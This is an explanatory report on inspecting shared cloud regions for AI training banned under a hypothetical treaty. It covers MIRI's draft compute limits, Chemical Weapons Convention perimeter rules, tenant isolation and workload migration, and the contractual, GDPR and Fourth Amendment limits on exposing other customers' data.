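# Inspecting multi-tenant cloud regions without exposing other customers' data

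## What is a shared cloud region, and what would inspectors come to check?

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one geographic area that a single company runs and rents to many customers at once. The biggest of these companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Their customers, or tenants, include hospitals, banks, shops, ministries and AI developers. A tenant normally doesn't know who else is using the same data centers.

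If governments agreed to limit AI development, one of them might suspect that forbidden work was under way in a shared cloud region and demand an inspection. Most of the equipment there would be doing unrelated work for other customers. Whether inspectors could confirm or rule out the suspicion without learning about those customers' business depends first on how a region works and what exactly the rule forbids.

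### From the region down to the chip

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has 39 regions containing 123 availability zones, according to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and physical security. Every AWS region has at least three zones, linked by dedicated fiber and located many kilometers apart but within 100 kilometers of each other. AWS notes that other providers often use "region" to mean a single data center. An accusation that names only a region could therefore refer to one building or to many buildings spread around a large city. It could also include sites outside the provider's own property, because AWS installs equipment on customers' premises and runs it as part of the same cloud.

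A data center houses its machines in halls, which are large rooms with shared power and cooling. Each hall has rows of racks, cabinets somewhat taller than a person, that hold servers containing processor chips. AI servers carry specialized chips, commonly eight per server in Nvidia's H100 generation. In a newer Nvidia design, the GB200 NVL72, a whole rack of 72 chips works as one machine. Providers connect AI servers through a fast internal network into pods, and all the chips in a pod can work on one job. Ordinary servers for websites and databases often share the site.

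The provider rents out this equipment in units of very different sizes. The smallest common unit is the virtual machine, a slice of a server that software presents as a separate computer, so one physical server can host many tenants at once. A tenant who doesn't want to share a server can rent a whole one. An AI developer who needs hundreds or thousands of chips reserves a pod, or part of one, for weeks or years.

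Tenants may choose the region and often the zone, but the provider's control plane chooses the rack. The control plane is the software that assigns machines, storage and network connections, and it can move a tenant elsewhere when a machine fails. Tenant isolation, a mixture of hardware and software barriers, keeps tenants from seeing or disturbing each other's work. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the outside of a rack whose work is running in it. That information is in the control plane's records, along with the same information about every other tenant.

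Some AI companies lease an entire building or campus instead of sharing one. The suspected activity is then confined to that site, where inspectors would find only one tenant's machines. They would have one tenant to negotiate with and would not risk exposing another tenant's data, such as a hospital's database. Privacy would still be a concern, because a company that runs a chatbot there handles many outsiders' conversations.

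### The rule

No government has signed an agreement of this kind, so the rule has to come from a draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers expect that superhuman AI built with present methods would lead to human extinction, published one in November 2025 with numbers specific enough to reason with. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes limits on training, the process that creates or changes a model. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations used. Inference, which means running a finished model, would remain legal under supervision.

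The last column of the table extends the draft's estimate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would need 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24.

| Operations in one training run | What the draft would require above this level | H100 chips that reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Advance report with all code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site | about 4 |
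| 10^23 | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | about 39 |
| 10^24 | Ban on training, apart from authorized exceptions such as medical or safety work | about 390 |

These limits are low by industry standards. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so either would have been illegal to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an estimated 30 or so models had already exceeded 10^25 operations by 2025. The drafters set cautious limits because nobody can tell in advance what a model of a given size will be able to do. They also cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, the limits would have to come down, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller jobs.

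The draft's second rule would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. (One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.) Sixteen is a compromise, because a lower number would be harder to enforce and a higher one would let an undeclared cluster reach the banned level too quickly. The drafters mention 8 as a possible replacement, and a note to *Article II*, a parallel treaty text published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It*, acknowledges that 16 is twice the limit the book had called clearly safe.

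Under the draft's definition, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links with a combined speed above 25 gigabits a second connect their servers, or if they work on a job together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough for a covered cluster, whoever rents them. Read literally, the definition would cover almost any hall with AI servers in a commercial region, even if twenty unrelated companies had each rented one server. The whole hall would then come under continuous monitoring by such means as resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements. The draft also includes a request that states avoid mixing AI chips with other computers in these facilities, though according to its commentary the inconvenience may not be worth it.

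Short-notice inspections would supplement that monitoring when it failed to resolve a suspicion. A tenant that declared inference might be training a model instead. Several accounts with different names might be contributing to one large run. A hall that the provider registered as ordinary storage might contain AI servers. In each case, inspectors need a few facts, none of them about other customers: which machines worked together, whether the work changed a model's parameters, how many operations it took, and whether anyone had approved it.

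### Why the neighbors get involved anyway

A forbidden job can take up little space. The 390 H100s in the table fill about 49 servers, or about a dozen racks at four servers per rack. One newer GB200 NVL72 rack has roughly the capacity of 180 H100s, and at the same efficiency it would pass 10^24 operations in about nine weeks. A job on one rack in a hall of several hundred could therefore break the agreement's central rule while every other rack was doing lawful work.

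Satellites and power meters outside the fence wouldn't pick it out either. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can easily find hidden sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents and can probably find those with 10,000. They consider the prospects unclear at 1,000 and think detection is quite difficult below 100. A cloud region's location is known, but its power draw is the sum of everything inside, so a few hundred chips more or less would be hard to notice.

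With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a tenant cannot easily scatter a large training run in small pieces across a region. Most of it has to stay inside one pod or a few neighboring ones. Inspectors could therefore hope to narrow the search to part of a hall, but they would need somebody to tell them truthfully which part, and the provider is best placed to do that.

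### What a challenge inspection is

The draft's short-notice inspection comes from the treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to the American Chemical Society, routine inspections under that treaty go to weapons-related sites and industrial plants using certain chemicals, while challenge inspections can go to any location in a member state that another member has concerns about.

The procedure is in *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. One state sends a request to the treaty organization. Under the convention's notification rules, the request must name the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provision that the other state may have broken and the information behind the concern. The organization's Director-General passes the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only within the first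 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The two states in dispute have no vote. The inspected state must give access to establish the relevant facts, but it may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty, an arrangement called managed access. The final report goes to all member states and includes a judgment on how well the inspected state cooperated.

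MIRI's version is weaker on the most important point, because either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own soil. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. The veto may be necessary to get either of them to sign, but it would make the most valuable inspections depend on the consent of the country under suspicion. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials could watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the requesting and the inspected state would have to accept the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

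Treaties of this type bind states, and they assign roles to the requesting state, the inspected state and the inspectorate that sends the team. The requesting state may also send an observer if the inspected state agrees. In a cloud region, however, the people who can answer the inspectors' questions have none of these roles. The cloud provider holds the keys, the floor plans and the control plane, and its contracts promise customers confidentiality. The suspected tenant may be guilty, but may equally be an innocent company with valuable models on those machines. The unrelated tenants are not involved in the dispute and will probably not hear of the visit until it is over, if at all. They could still be harmed if the inspectors see too much or if a machine they depend on goes down.

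These parties may be in different countries. AWS runs regions in many places, including China, the Middle East, South Africa and South America, and the state that must give inspectors access is normally the one where the building stands. That state may have little power over a foreign tenant who works remotely. Governments already worry about foreign tenants renting computing power this way. In mid-November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

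### Where the politics stands

As of early December 2026, no state has a right under any agreement to inspect another's data centers for AI work. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI to continue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Its official name, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, can mislead because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas MIRI's draft reserves the word for a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of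 humanity.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported at the end of the month that neither government had explained how that would work in practice. In any case, a promise about military decisions would not give inspectors access to a commercial server hall. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

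Scher and colleagues, who want inspections, acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI sketches a gradual route to an agreement that starts with commitments not to use AI for certain attacks, followed by secure channels between officials and advance notice of major training runs, then joint tests of verification methods, and finally a binding treaty. September's incident channel corresponds to an early step on that route. The Safe AI Forum, a group that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper on verification methods on November 24. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others, and calls for more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry before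 anyone settles on a practical arrangement.

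## Where can the perimeter be drawn when the suspected work has no walls of its own?

A government that requests a challenge inspection must specify the place it wants inspectors to enter. At a chemical works, this is usually a building or a fenced site. A job in a cloud region runs on whatever machines the provider's software assigns it, and any wall or fence around those machines also surrounds other customers' machines.

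In a hypothetical region, 3,000 AI servers with eight chips each stand in one building on a fenced campus. The building has four halls of 750 servers, all rented out among 300 tenants. The suspected tenant's job runs on 512 servers, or 4,096 chips, in two of the halls. The tenant keeps its training data and saved copies of its model on storage machines in another building, outside the fence. If the chips are H100s and run as efficiently as MIRI's draft assumes, the job would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in a little under three days. The other 299 tenants rent the remaining 2,488 servers, an average of about eight each.

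### What the chemical weapons rules would enclose

*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the most detailed perimeter rules in any existing treaty of this kind. The requesting state draws the first version, called the requested perimeter, if possible on a site diagram with coordinates to the nearest second. The line must run at least 10 meters outside any building and any security enclosure that the state wants to include. It may not cut through an existing security enclosure, such as a fenced compound. If the drawing breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it.

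A perimeter drawn 10 meters outside the hypothetical building encloses all four halls. The requesting state may suspect only two of them, but it cannot limit its request to those two, let alone to 512 servers. The perimeter therefore includes every tenant, and 83% of the servers inside it are unrelated to the suspicion.

Negotiation cannot shrink this area, because any alternative perimeter the inspected state proposes must contain the whole of the requested one. The state has 24 hours from the team's arrival in the country to reject the requested perimeter and propose an alternative. To stay close to the original, the alternative should meet at least two of three conditions: its area isn't much larger, it runs a short and uniform distance outside the requested perimeter, and part of the requested perimeter is visible from it. If the two sides still disagree, the inspected state must bring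 the team to the alternative perimeter within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. They can keep negotiating there for another 72 hours, after which the alternative becomes final.

A larger perimeter at a chemical works may mean a longer walk to the suspicious building, but on a cloud campus it could bring in a second data center and several hundred more tenants. A government that wanted to obstruct the inspection would have a reason to propose a larger perimeter, because each extra tenant gives it another confidentiality claim to raise.

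The timetable is also slow for this purpose. The inspected state must give access inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours (four and a half days) of the team entering the country. The suspected job, starting from zero, needs less than three days to break the central rule of MIRI's draft. MIRI's limit of 24 hours to open the site is better, though 4,096 H100s could still complete about a third of the banned amount in that time.

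The procedure is shorter for declared facilities. If the requested perimeter lies within a facility's declared boundary, that boundary becomes the final perimeter unless the inspected state agrees to a smaller one. The team must reach the final perimeter within 24 hours. MIRI's draft would require all but the smallest AI clusters to be declared, so an AI agreement that copied this rule would settle most perimeters when providers filed their declarations, before any dispute arose.

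Those declarations could cover areas smaller than a fenced site. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, defines three nested levels of industrial facility. A plant site is everything one operator runs at one location with shared infrastructure, such as utilities and offices. A plant is a fairly self-contained area or building within the site, and a unit is the equipment needed for one process. These correspond quite well to a data center's campus, halls and pods. The convention uses the smaller levels for declaring chemical production, but its challenge inspection perimeter is still an external boundary. Negotiators of an AI agreement could allow an internal one.

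Nobody knows how the perimeter talks would go in a real dispute. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. The OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, still prepares for one, and in April 2025 it trained 18 inspectors in diplomatic negotiation.

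### How a provider keeps its tenants apart

Inside the building, most of the boundaries between tenants are software. An inspector who wants a tighter perimeter than the outer wall has to know what these boundaries consist of.

On a shared server, a program called a hypervisor divides the machine into virtual machines. Amazon's hypervisor, described in AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, gives each virtual machine its own part of the memory and processors, and it can assign whole devices, including AI chips, to one virtual machine. Separate cards inside the server handle its connections to storage and the network, so a tenant's program never controls them directly. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports that Amazon has mathematically proved that one part of its newest hypervisor keeps virtual machines from reading or altering each other's data. The proof covers starting,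 running and shutting down a virtual machine on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Amazon has also designed the system so that its own staff cannot read customers' memory. A provider willing to help inspectors therefore couldn't simply show them what was in a tenant's virtual machine.

AWS rents out whole servers in several versions, including "bare metal", in which the tenant's software runs directly on the processors without a hypervisor. Amazon's cards still control the network, the storage and the server's basic software. The server is the tenant's only while the provider's settings assign it to them, and it looks the same as the one next to it.

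Large training jobs normally take whole servers. In *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a study of congestion in shared AI clusters, each job occupies one or more servers, and the tenants mainly share the network between them. This helps inspectors because they can draw the perimeter around whole servers. The perimeter is harder to draw around smaller jobs, which can share a chip. Nvidia's software can split one H100 into as many as seven parts, and a provider can give each part to a different tenant. Those tenants would probably all be running small models.

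Tenants' servers also plug into the same network switches, and software creates a virtual network for each tenant on top of them. Amazon's newer cards encrypt the traffic between servers that have them, using keys that exist in readable form only inside the cards. An inspector who connected a device to a switch would collect many tenants' encrypted traffic in one stream.

Storage is usually on different machines from the server that uses it, and the server reaches it over the network. The suspected tenant in the invented region would still see that storage as an ordinary disk or folder. Many cloud services don't give the customer a particular machine at all. Brackett (2025) explains in *Cloudbusting* that the customer often rents a function, such as data storage or analysis, that isn't tied to specific hardware.

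Amazon's control plane records that 512 servers in two halls belong to one customer. It also sends each server its commands to start or stop a tenant's machines, and a card in the server authenticates and logs every command. The customer sees much less. Tenants can ask how close their machines are to each other in the network, but AWS's *InstanceTopology* explains that Amazon scrambles the location codes separately for each account. Two tenants on the same server receive different codes, so they can't discover that they are neighbors by comparing them. Even a tenant that wanted to clear its name could not lead inspectors to its own racks.

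### How quickly the dividing lines move

Providers often move tenants between machines, mostly for maintenance. Google can move an ordinary virtual machine while it is running. It copies the memory to a new server, pauses the machine, sends whatever changed during the copy and resumes the machine there. The pause is typically much shorter than a second, according to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*. The work is now in a different rack, but the tenant's addresses and data stay the same, so the move isn't visible from outside the provider.

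AI machines are harder to move. Google's virtual machines with AI chips have to stop, with 60 minutes' warning for most chip types and 10 minutes for some of the newest. A machine that stops often restarts elsewhere. AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works* explains that a machine in Amazon's cloud usually restarts on a different physical server. It loses the data in its memory and on its local disks, but the control plane reconnects its remote storage and network. A training job can survive this because training software regularly saves its progress.

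Google's restriction is one company's policy, and the technology allows more movement. Virtual machines that use Nvidia's virtual chips can move between servers without stopping, according to NVIDIA's *Live Migration*. Zabreyko and colleagues built a prototype on five single-chip servers that saves one part of a training job, sends it to another server and resumes, with about nine seconds of overhead. They want to do this routinely because gathering a job's scattered parts reduces congestion. In their simulation of a busy cluster with 1,024 chips, the system looked for better placements every 102 minutes on average and usually had to move no more than two parts of a job. If providers adopted the method, a list of the servers running a job could go out of date several times a day, even if no one was trying to hide anything.

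The perimeter changes more completely when a rental ends. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work* describes reservations of AI servers for between one day and 182 days. A customer can have up to 64 servers in one block and 256 across several, so two customers at that limit could together have enough servers for the suspected job. Thirty minutes before most reservations end, Amazon starts shutting down the tenant's machines and cleaning them for the next customer. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024) announced that these reservations can start almost immediately. The suspected servers could therefore be cleaned and rented to a hospital or a bank within the chemical convention's 12 hours of notice.

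Physical limits slow some of this down. A job running on 512 servers can move as a whole only if 512 other suitable servers are free. The invented region is fully rented, so its provider would have to evict someone. A region of the same size with a fifth of its servers idle would have 600 free, which is enough.

Moving to another region takes longer. *Green Distributed AI Training* (2025), which discusses moving AI jobs between small data centers, identifies transferring large saved states between sites as the main remaining delay, now that the pause itself can last less than a second.

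### Five places to draw the line

The table compares five possible boundaries in the invented region.

| Boundary | What it encloses | Unrelated tenants it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | All 3,000 servers and everything else inside the fence | All 299, with 83% of the servers | Storage outside the fence; other sites working on the same job |
| The two halls | 1,500 servers | Roughly 120 to 295, with 66% of the servers | Parts of the job in the other halls; hidden rooms; storage |
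| Pod | Servers on one fast internal network | None if the job fills its pods; otherwise the tenants in the rest | Parts of the job in other pods; storage |
| Tenant account | The servers, storage and networks assigned to one customer, wherever they are | None, apart from shared equipment | Other accounts taking part under different names |
| Chip serial numbers | 4,096 listed chips | None at first; later, whoever rents the chips next | Work that has moved to other chips; storage |

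The number of other tenants with servers in the two halls depends on how the provider places its customers. If every other tenant rents about eight servers and has them all in one hall, the 988 unrelated servers in the two halls belong to about 120 tenants. If the provider scatters servers at random, about 295 of the 299 tenants will have at least one there, so halving the floor area inside the perimeter might exclude almost no tenants. A perimeter drawn around halls also depends on the building having no rooms that inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests adapting design information verification, a practice of nuclear inspectors, to check that a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared AI machines.

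A perimeter drawn around pods follows the layout of the network. AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* describes a layered network in which servers that share a switching point in the bottom layer are physically close, and servers connected only through the top layer are further apart. If the invented region had pods of 256 servers and the suspected job filled two, a perimeter around both would enclose no other tenants' servers. If the job were spread over three pods, a third of the enclosed servers would belong to others. Scattered placement is common. Zabreyko and colleagues, analyzing a report from the Chinese provider Alibaba, found that almost half its jobs were fragmented across racks.

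Negotiators could make the perimeter around a pod more physical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the speed of the connections into and out of a group of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a link to the outside that can carry a chatbot's text but is too slow for training efficiently across groups. An inspector could check this limit at the cable. But the limit would have to be in place before the inspection, and it would leave the provider less free to use the chips for other jobs.

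The account line is the only one of the five that reaches the storage outside the fence without also enclosing many other customers. It is also the easiest to defeat, since a customer only has to register a second company. If two accounts supply 256 servers each and the accusation names only one, half of the job is outside the line. Payments or network traffic between the accounts might reveal the link, but the provider holds those records, and it is hard to say how far inspectors can rely on them.

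The perimeter could be drawn around a list of chip serial numbers, which has the advantage of identifying physical objects. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because new training methods will let many sites work as one and partly because few companies make the chips. They mention groups of around 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large run, and the suspected job, at 4,096 chips, is nearly that size. A chip register would help inspectors check whether a declared hall contained the right hardware. It works less well as the boundary of an inspection because the suspicion concerns a job, and the job can move off the chips. If inspectors obtained the list a day late, the chips on it might already be running other customers' work.

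Inspectors can check a perimeter around a campus or hall by eye, but it includes many other customers. A perimeter around specific pods, accounts or chips can exclude those customers, but inspectors need the provider's records to know where to draw it.

### A wide outer line and a narrow inner scope

An agreement could use two boundaries instead. The outer boundary would determine what the provider must freeze and what inspectors may watch, and the inner one would determine what inspectors may examine. In the invented region, the outer boundary could be the campus fence. The inner one would at first cover the suspected tenant's 512 servers, its storage and the control-plane records about both.

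The chemical convention already works somewhat like this. Inspectors may watch the exits from a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. Before going in, they write a plan naming the areas they want to enter, and they negotiate access to each one. They don't necessarily look at everything a company has inside the perimeter. Counting the tenants inside the perimeter therefore overstates their exposure, provided that the scope of access inside it stays narrow.

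A cloud campus is harder to watch than a chemical plant. The convention's exit rules concern vehicles, which inspectors log and film, and some of which they may inspect. This would help against a truck full of servers but not against data leaving over the network. A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second could transfer it in 16 seconds. The accused state doesn't have to start logging even vehicles until 12 hours after the team enters the country, so a full day can pass between the notice and the first log entry. An AI agreement would need an equivalent rule for data that takes effect when the notice arrives. It could require the provider to keep its network logs and suspend deletion of the suspected tenant's files.

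"Freeze" also needs a definition that the other customers can accept. Switching off the campus would keep the machines in place but would stop the work of 299 innocent customers and erase whatever was in memory. A ban on reassigning any server would be milder but still disruptive. If the unrelated servers were reassigned every two weeks on average, about 180 would become free each day, and a hold of four and a half days would keep about 800 from their next customers. The convention forbids exit monitoring that unreasonably hampers a facility's normal operation, and a cloud provider would have a strong case under a similar rule.

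A less disruptive arrangement would freeze records across the whole campus but freeze machines only within the inner scope. The provider would preserve the control plane's history of who had which server, including entries about unrelated tenants, without showing those entries to anyone. It would stop moving or cleaning the 512 suspected servers. Other tenants could continue to start, stop and move their work, since the preserved history would show where everything had been. Most of the disruption would fall on the suspected tenant, which is hard on it if it is innocent.

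*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes a technical design with the same separation. Devices on the network cables would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a monitored group of AI servers, including other tenants' traffic. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints, while the data stayed with the operator. The verifier could later demand that randomly chosen parts of the data be checked inside the data center. The two sides would negotiate the size of a monitored group. To inspect one tenant, they would also have to agree to limit the random choices to the inner scope, or another tenant's traffic could be checked. The devices have to be in place before the suspected work begins, so they can't help with an inspection of a region that never installed them.

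A wide outer perimeter helps when the first guess is wrong. Suppose the records show that the suspected tenant also used 64 servers in a third hall. The inspectors can extend the inner scope to them without negotiating a new perimeter, because the records for that hall are already frozen. This flexibility is also the main danger for the neighbors, because an inner scope that inspectors can extend at will doesn't protect them. A state looking for commercial secrets would always find a reason to look at one more rack. The agreement could require a specific link to the suspected job before each extension, such as a shared account, a payment or traffic between the machines, and could let the inspected state challenge it. The convention's instruction to begin with the least intrusive procedure also favors a narrow scope, but it lets the inspectors judge when they need to go further.

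Two lines on one campus still can't contain a job that runs on several campuses. The hypothetical tenant's storage is already outside the fence, and a second group of chips could be in another country. The provider can freeze the account's records at any site it operates, as long as the governments there permit it. But inspectors at the first site have no right to enter the second, so someone would have to make a new request, with a new perimeter and a new notice period.

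## What could inspectors learn about other customers, and who objects?

Even with a narrow inner scope, inspectors would walk past other customers' machines and rely on records that list those customers. How much they could learn about those customers depends on how deeply they inspect.

| Depth of access | What it could expose | Whom that could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Walking the halls | Number and type of machines, custom hardware, spare capacity, customers' locked cages, positions of guards, cameras and cables | Mainly the provider; also tenants who install their own equipment |
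| Reading the provider's records | Customers' names, contacts and bills; how many chips each one rents, where and when | Tenants with secret plans, including government agencies |
| Reading memory, storage or network traffic | Model weights, program code, training data, chatbot prompts, personal records | AI developers and other businesses; patients, bank customers and chatbot users |

### From the aisle to the data

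A walk through a hyperscaler's data hall reveals more about the provider than about its tenants. An inspector can't tell whose work a server is running, but can count racks, recognize custom hardware and estimate how much of the hall is idle. Competitors would want this information, and a rival government could use it to estimate the host country's AI capacity. An inspector could also see where cameras and cable entries are, which would help a saboteur.

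Tenants are easier to identify in colocation buildings, where companies put their own servers in rented racks or cages. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, estimate that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. They note that the landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. An inspector might be able to identify them from the equipment in the cages.

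The provider's records contain much more. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) counts names, phone numbers, email addresses and billing information as account information. The control plane also records which servers each customer used and when. Suppose a drug company that normally rents eight AI servers rents 200 for three weeks and then goes back to eight. A competitor who saw this might guess that the company had trained its own model, and roughly how large the model was.

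Removing the names would help only partly. The 299 unrelated tenants in the invented region rent an average of about eight servers each, so one with 200 would stand out in an anonymous list. Replacing names with codes doesn't exempt the records from privacy law either. Microsoft's standard data protection addendum (2025) treats such coded identifiers as personal data.

At the deepest level, inspectors could read the contents of customers' work. An AI developer's most valuable data is usually its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Cankaya designs for the worst case, in which the verifying government and its companies are trying to steal the other side's weights, code and training data. A hospital's database would expose patients who have never heard of the cloud provider. Leaks at this level are the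 hardest to repair, because nobody can recall a copied model or a published medical record.

### What providers have promised their customers

AWS promises not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding government order requires it. "Content" means the data and software that customers put into the cloud and the results they get out. The promise doesn't cover account information, which falls under a separate privacy notice. AWS's contract therefore gives weaker protection to account information, which inspectors would want first, than to content, which they should need least.

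Microsoft's promise is broader, covering content, personal data and any other confidential customer information that Microsoft processes in providing its services. It promises to reject outside requests for this data unless the law requires it to comply, and to try to send the requester to the customer instead. It also promises not to give any third party blanket access to the data or the encryption keys that protect it.

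Both companies' contracts make an exception for legal duties, so they wouldn't stop an inspection required by the host state's law. A letter from an international inspectorate might not be enough, since AWS refers to orders from a "governmental body", in which case a national authority would have to issue the order. Without such a law, a provider that let inspectors in as a favor to its government could breach its contract with every customer whose data they saw.

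The promise to notify customers is more awkward. Both companies say they will tell a customer about a demand for its data unless the law forbids it. In an inspection, that notice would warn the suspected tenant, who could start deleting files. The implementing law would have to delay it at least until the provider had frozen the records.

Providers could also ask customers to consent in advance. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version on its website, and customers accept it by continuing to use the service. Microsoft generally fixes its terms for the length of a subscription, so a new clause would apply to many customers only at renewal. Such clauses would address the complaint that tenants never agreed to inspections, though customers would have little choice if every large provider adopted one. Consent would also let a company accept a risk only to its own secrets, not waive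 the privacy of others, such as a hospital's patients.

Compensation is a bigger gap. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the value of a customer's content, and it caps its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A start-up that had paid $1 million in that period could recover at most $1 million, and possibly nothing, after losing a model worth $50 million. For customers in the European Union, AWS lifts these limits if it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The inspectorate might not pay either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when its own staff breach confidentiality. An AI agreement would need a compensation fund or a host government willing to cover the loss.

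Providers already let outsiders into shared buildings. Microsoft hires independent auditors to check its security at least once a year, and it allows a customer to send an accredited audit firm if the standard reports don't meet the customer's legal needs. Microsoft and the customer agree on the scope beforehand, and the auditor may not see other customers' data or enter facilities unrelated to the service. An inspection could borrow these limits, but the auditors give reasonable notice, come during business hours, and don't work for a rival government.

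A provider that dislikes the new rules can also leave. Microsoft reserves the right to change or end a service in any country where a government requirement makes it a hardship to continue. This threat might worry a small country considering whether to join. It would matter less in the United States, where Microsoft is based.

### Privacy law and professional secrecy

*Article 48 Transfers or disclosures not authorised by Union law*, part of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers orders from courts and authorities outside the EU to hand over personal data. Such an order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement between the requesting country and the EU or a member state. Companies can still use the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad.

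An inspection treaty would be an international agreement, so this objection is weaker than it first appears. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) lists a legal obligation under an international agreement as a possible ground for disclosure. The company also needs a legal ground for transferring the data out of the EU. The agreement itself can provide this ground if it contains adequate safeguards, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities*, which summarizes draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board. Otherwise the company needs another ground.

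A treaty between only the United States and China would not satisfy Article 48 of the GDPR, because neither the EU nor any of its members would have joined. This could matter even for a cloud region in Virginia if a European hospital kept its records there. Either European governments would have to join, or inspectors would have to avoid reading European personal data. The second option looks easier, since inspectors don't need any information about patients. The GDPR would then restrict how inspectors work but would not bar them from the site.

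Some customers have stricter confidentiality duties. Lawyers and doctors can commit a crime by letting outsiders see their clients' information, and banks face similar rules in countries with bank-secrecy statutes. Bechtle's *Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, a reseller's page, describes an amendment for customers bound by professional secrecy, in which Microsoft acknowledges the risk of criminal sanctions. Such a customer might fear prosecution at home even if the provider obeyed the law where the data center stands. The host state cannot remove that risk for a foreign customer, so either the customer's own government would have to change its law or the inspection would have to avoid the customer's files.

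### Who may consent to a search?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people against unreasonable searches, and a treaty cannot override it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires either consent or a warrant for chemical challenge inspections. Under its rules, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the Bureau sends the site a notice that includes the requesting state's evidence or reasons. The owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge has four hours to consent. If they don't, the Bureau helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant, and the inspection then follows the warrant's terms. The rules limit an inspection to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

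This scheme fits a cloud region badly because the rules assume that whoever runs a building can consent to an inspection of everything in it. Amazon owns and operates its servers, so it could apparently consent on behalf of 300 tenants without asking any of them. A company with its own locked cage in a colocation building would have a better claim to be an occupant than a cloud tenant would. American courts might still decide that tenants keep privacy rights in their data that a provider cannot waive.

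If the provider refused, the government would have to persuade a judge to issue a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment allows only with probable cause and a specific description of the place to be searched. The requesting government's evidence might come from spying that it didn't want to reveal in an American court. Evidence about one tenant would also be a poor reason to search the machines of 299 others. A warrant for 512 listed servers and the records about them would be much easier to justify, which is another argument for a narrow inner scope.

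Legislators could try to secure consent in advance by making it a condition of running a registered AI cluster. The chemical rules don't impose such a condition, and even a company that has signed an agreement on how its site will be inspected can still refuse a challenge inspection. Courts might not accept a blanket waiver, so this objection can still delay inspections and limit their scope. Nobody has yet tested how quickly a judge would act.

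### What the drug companies feared

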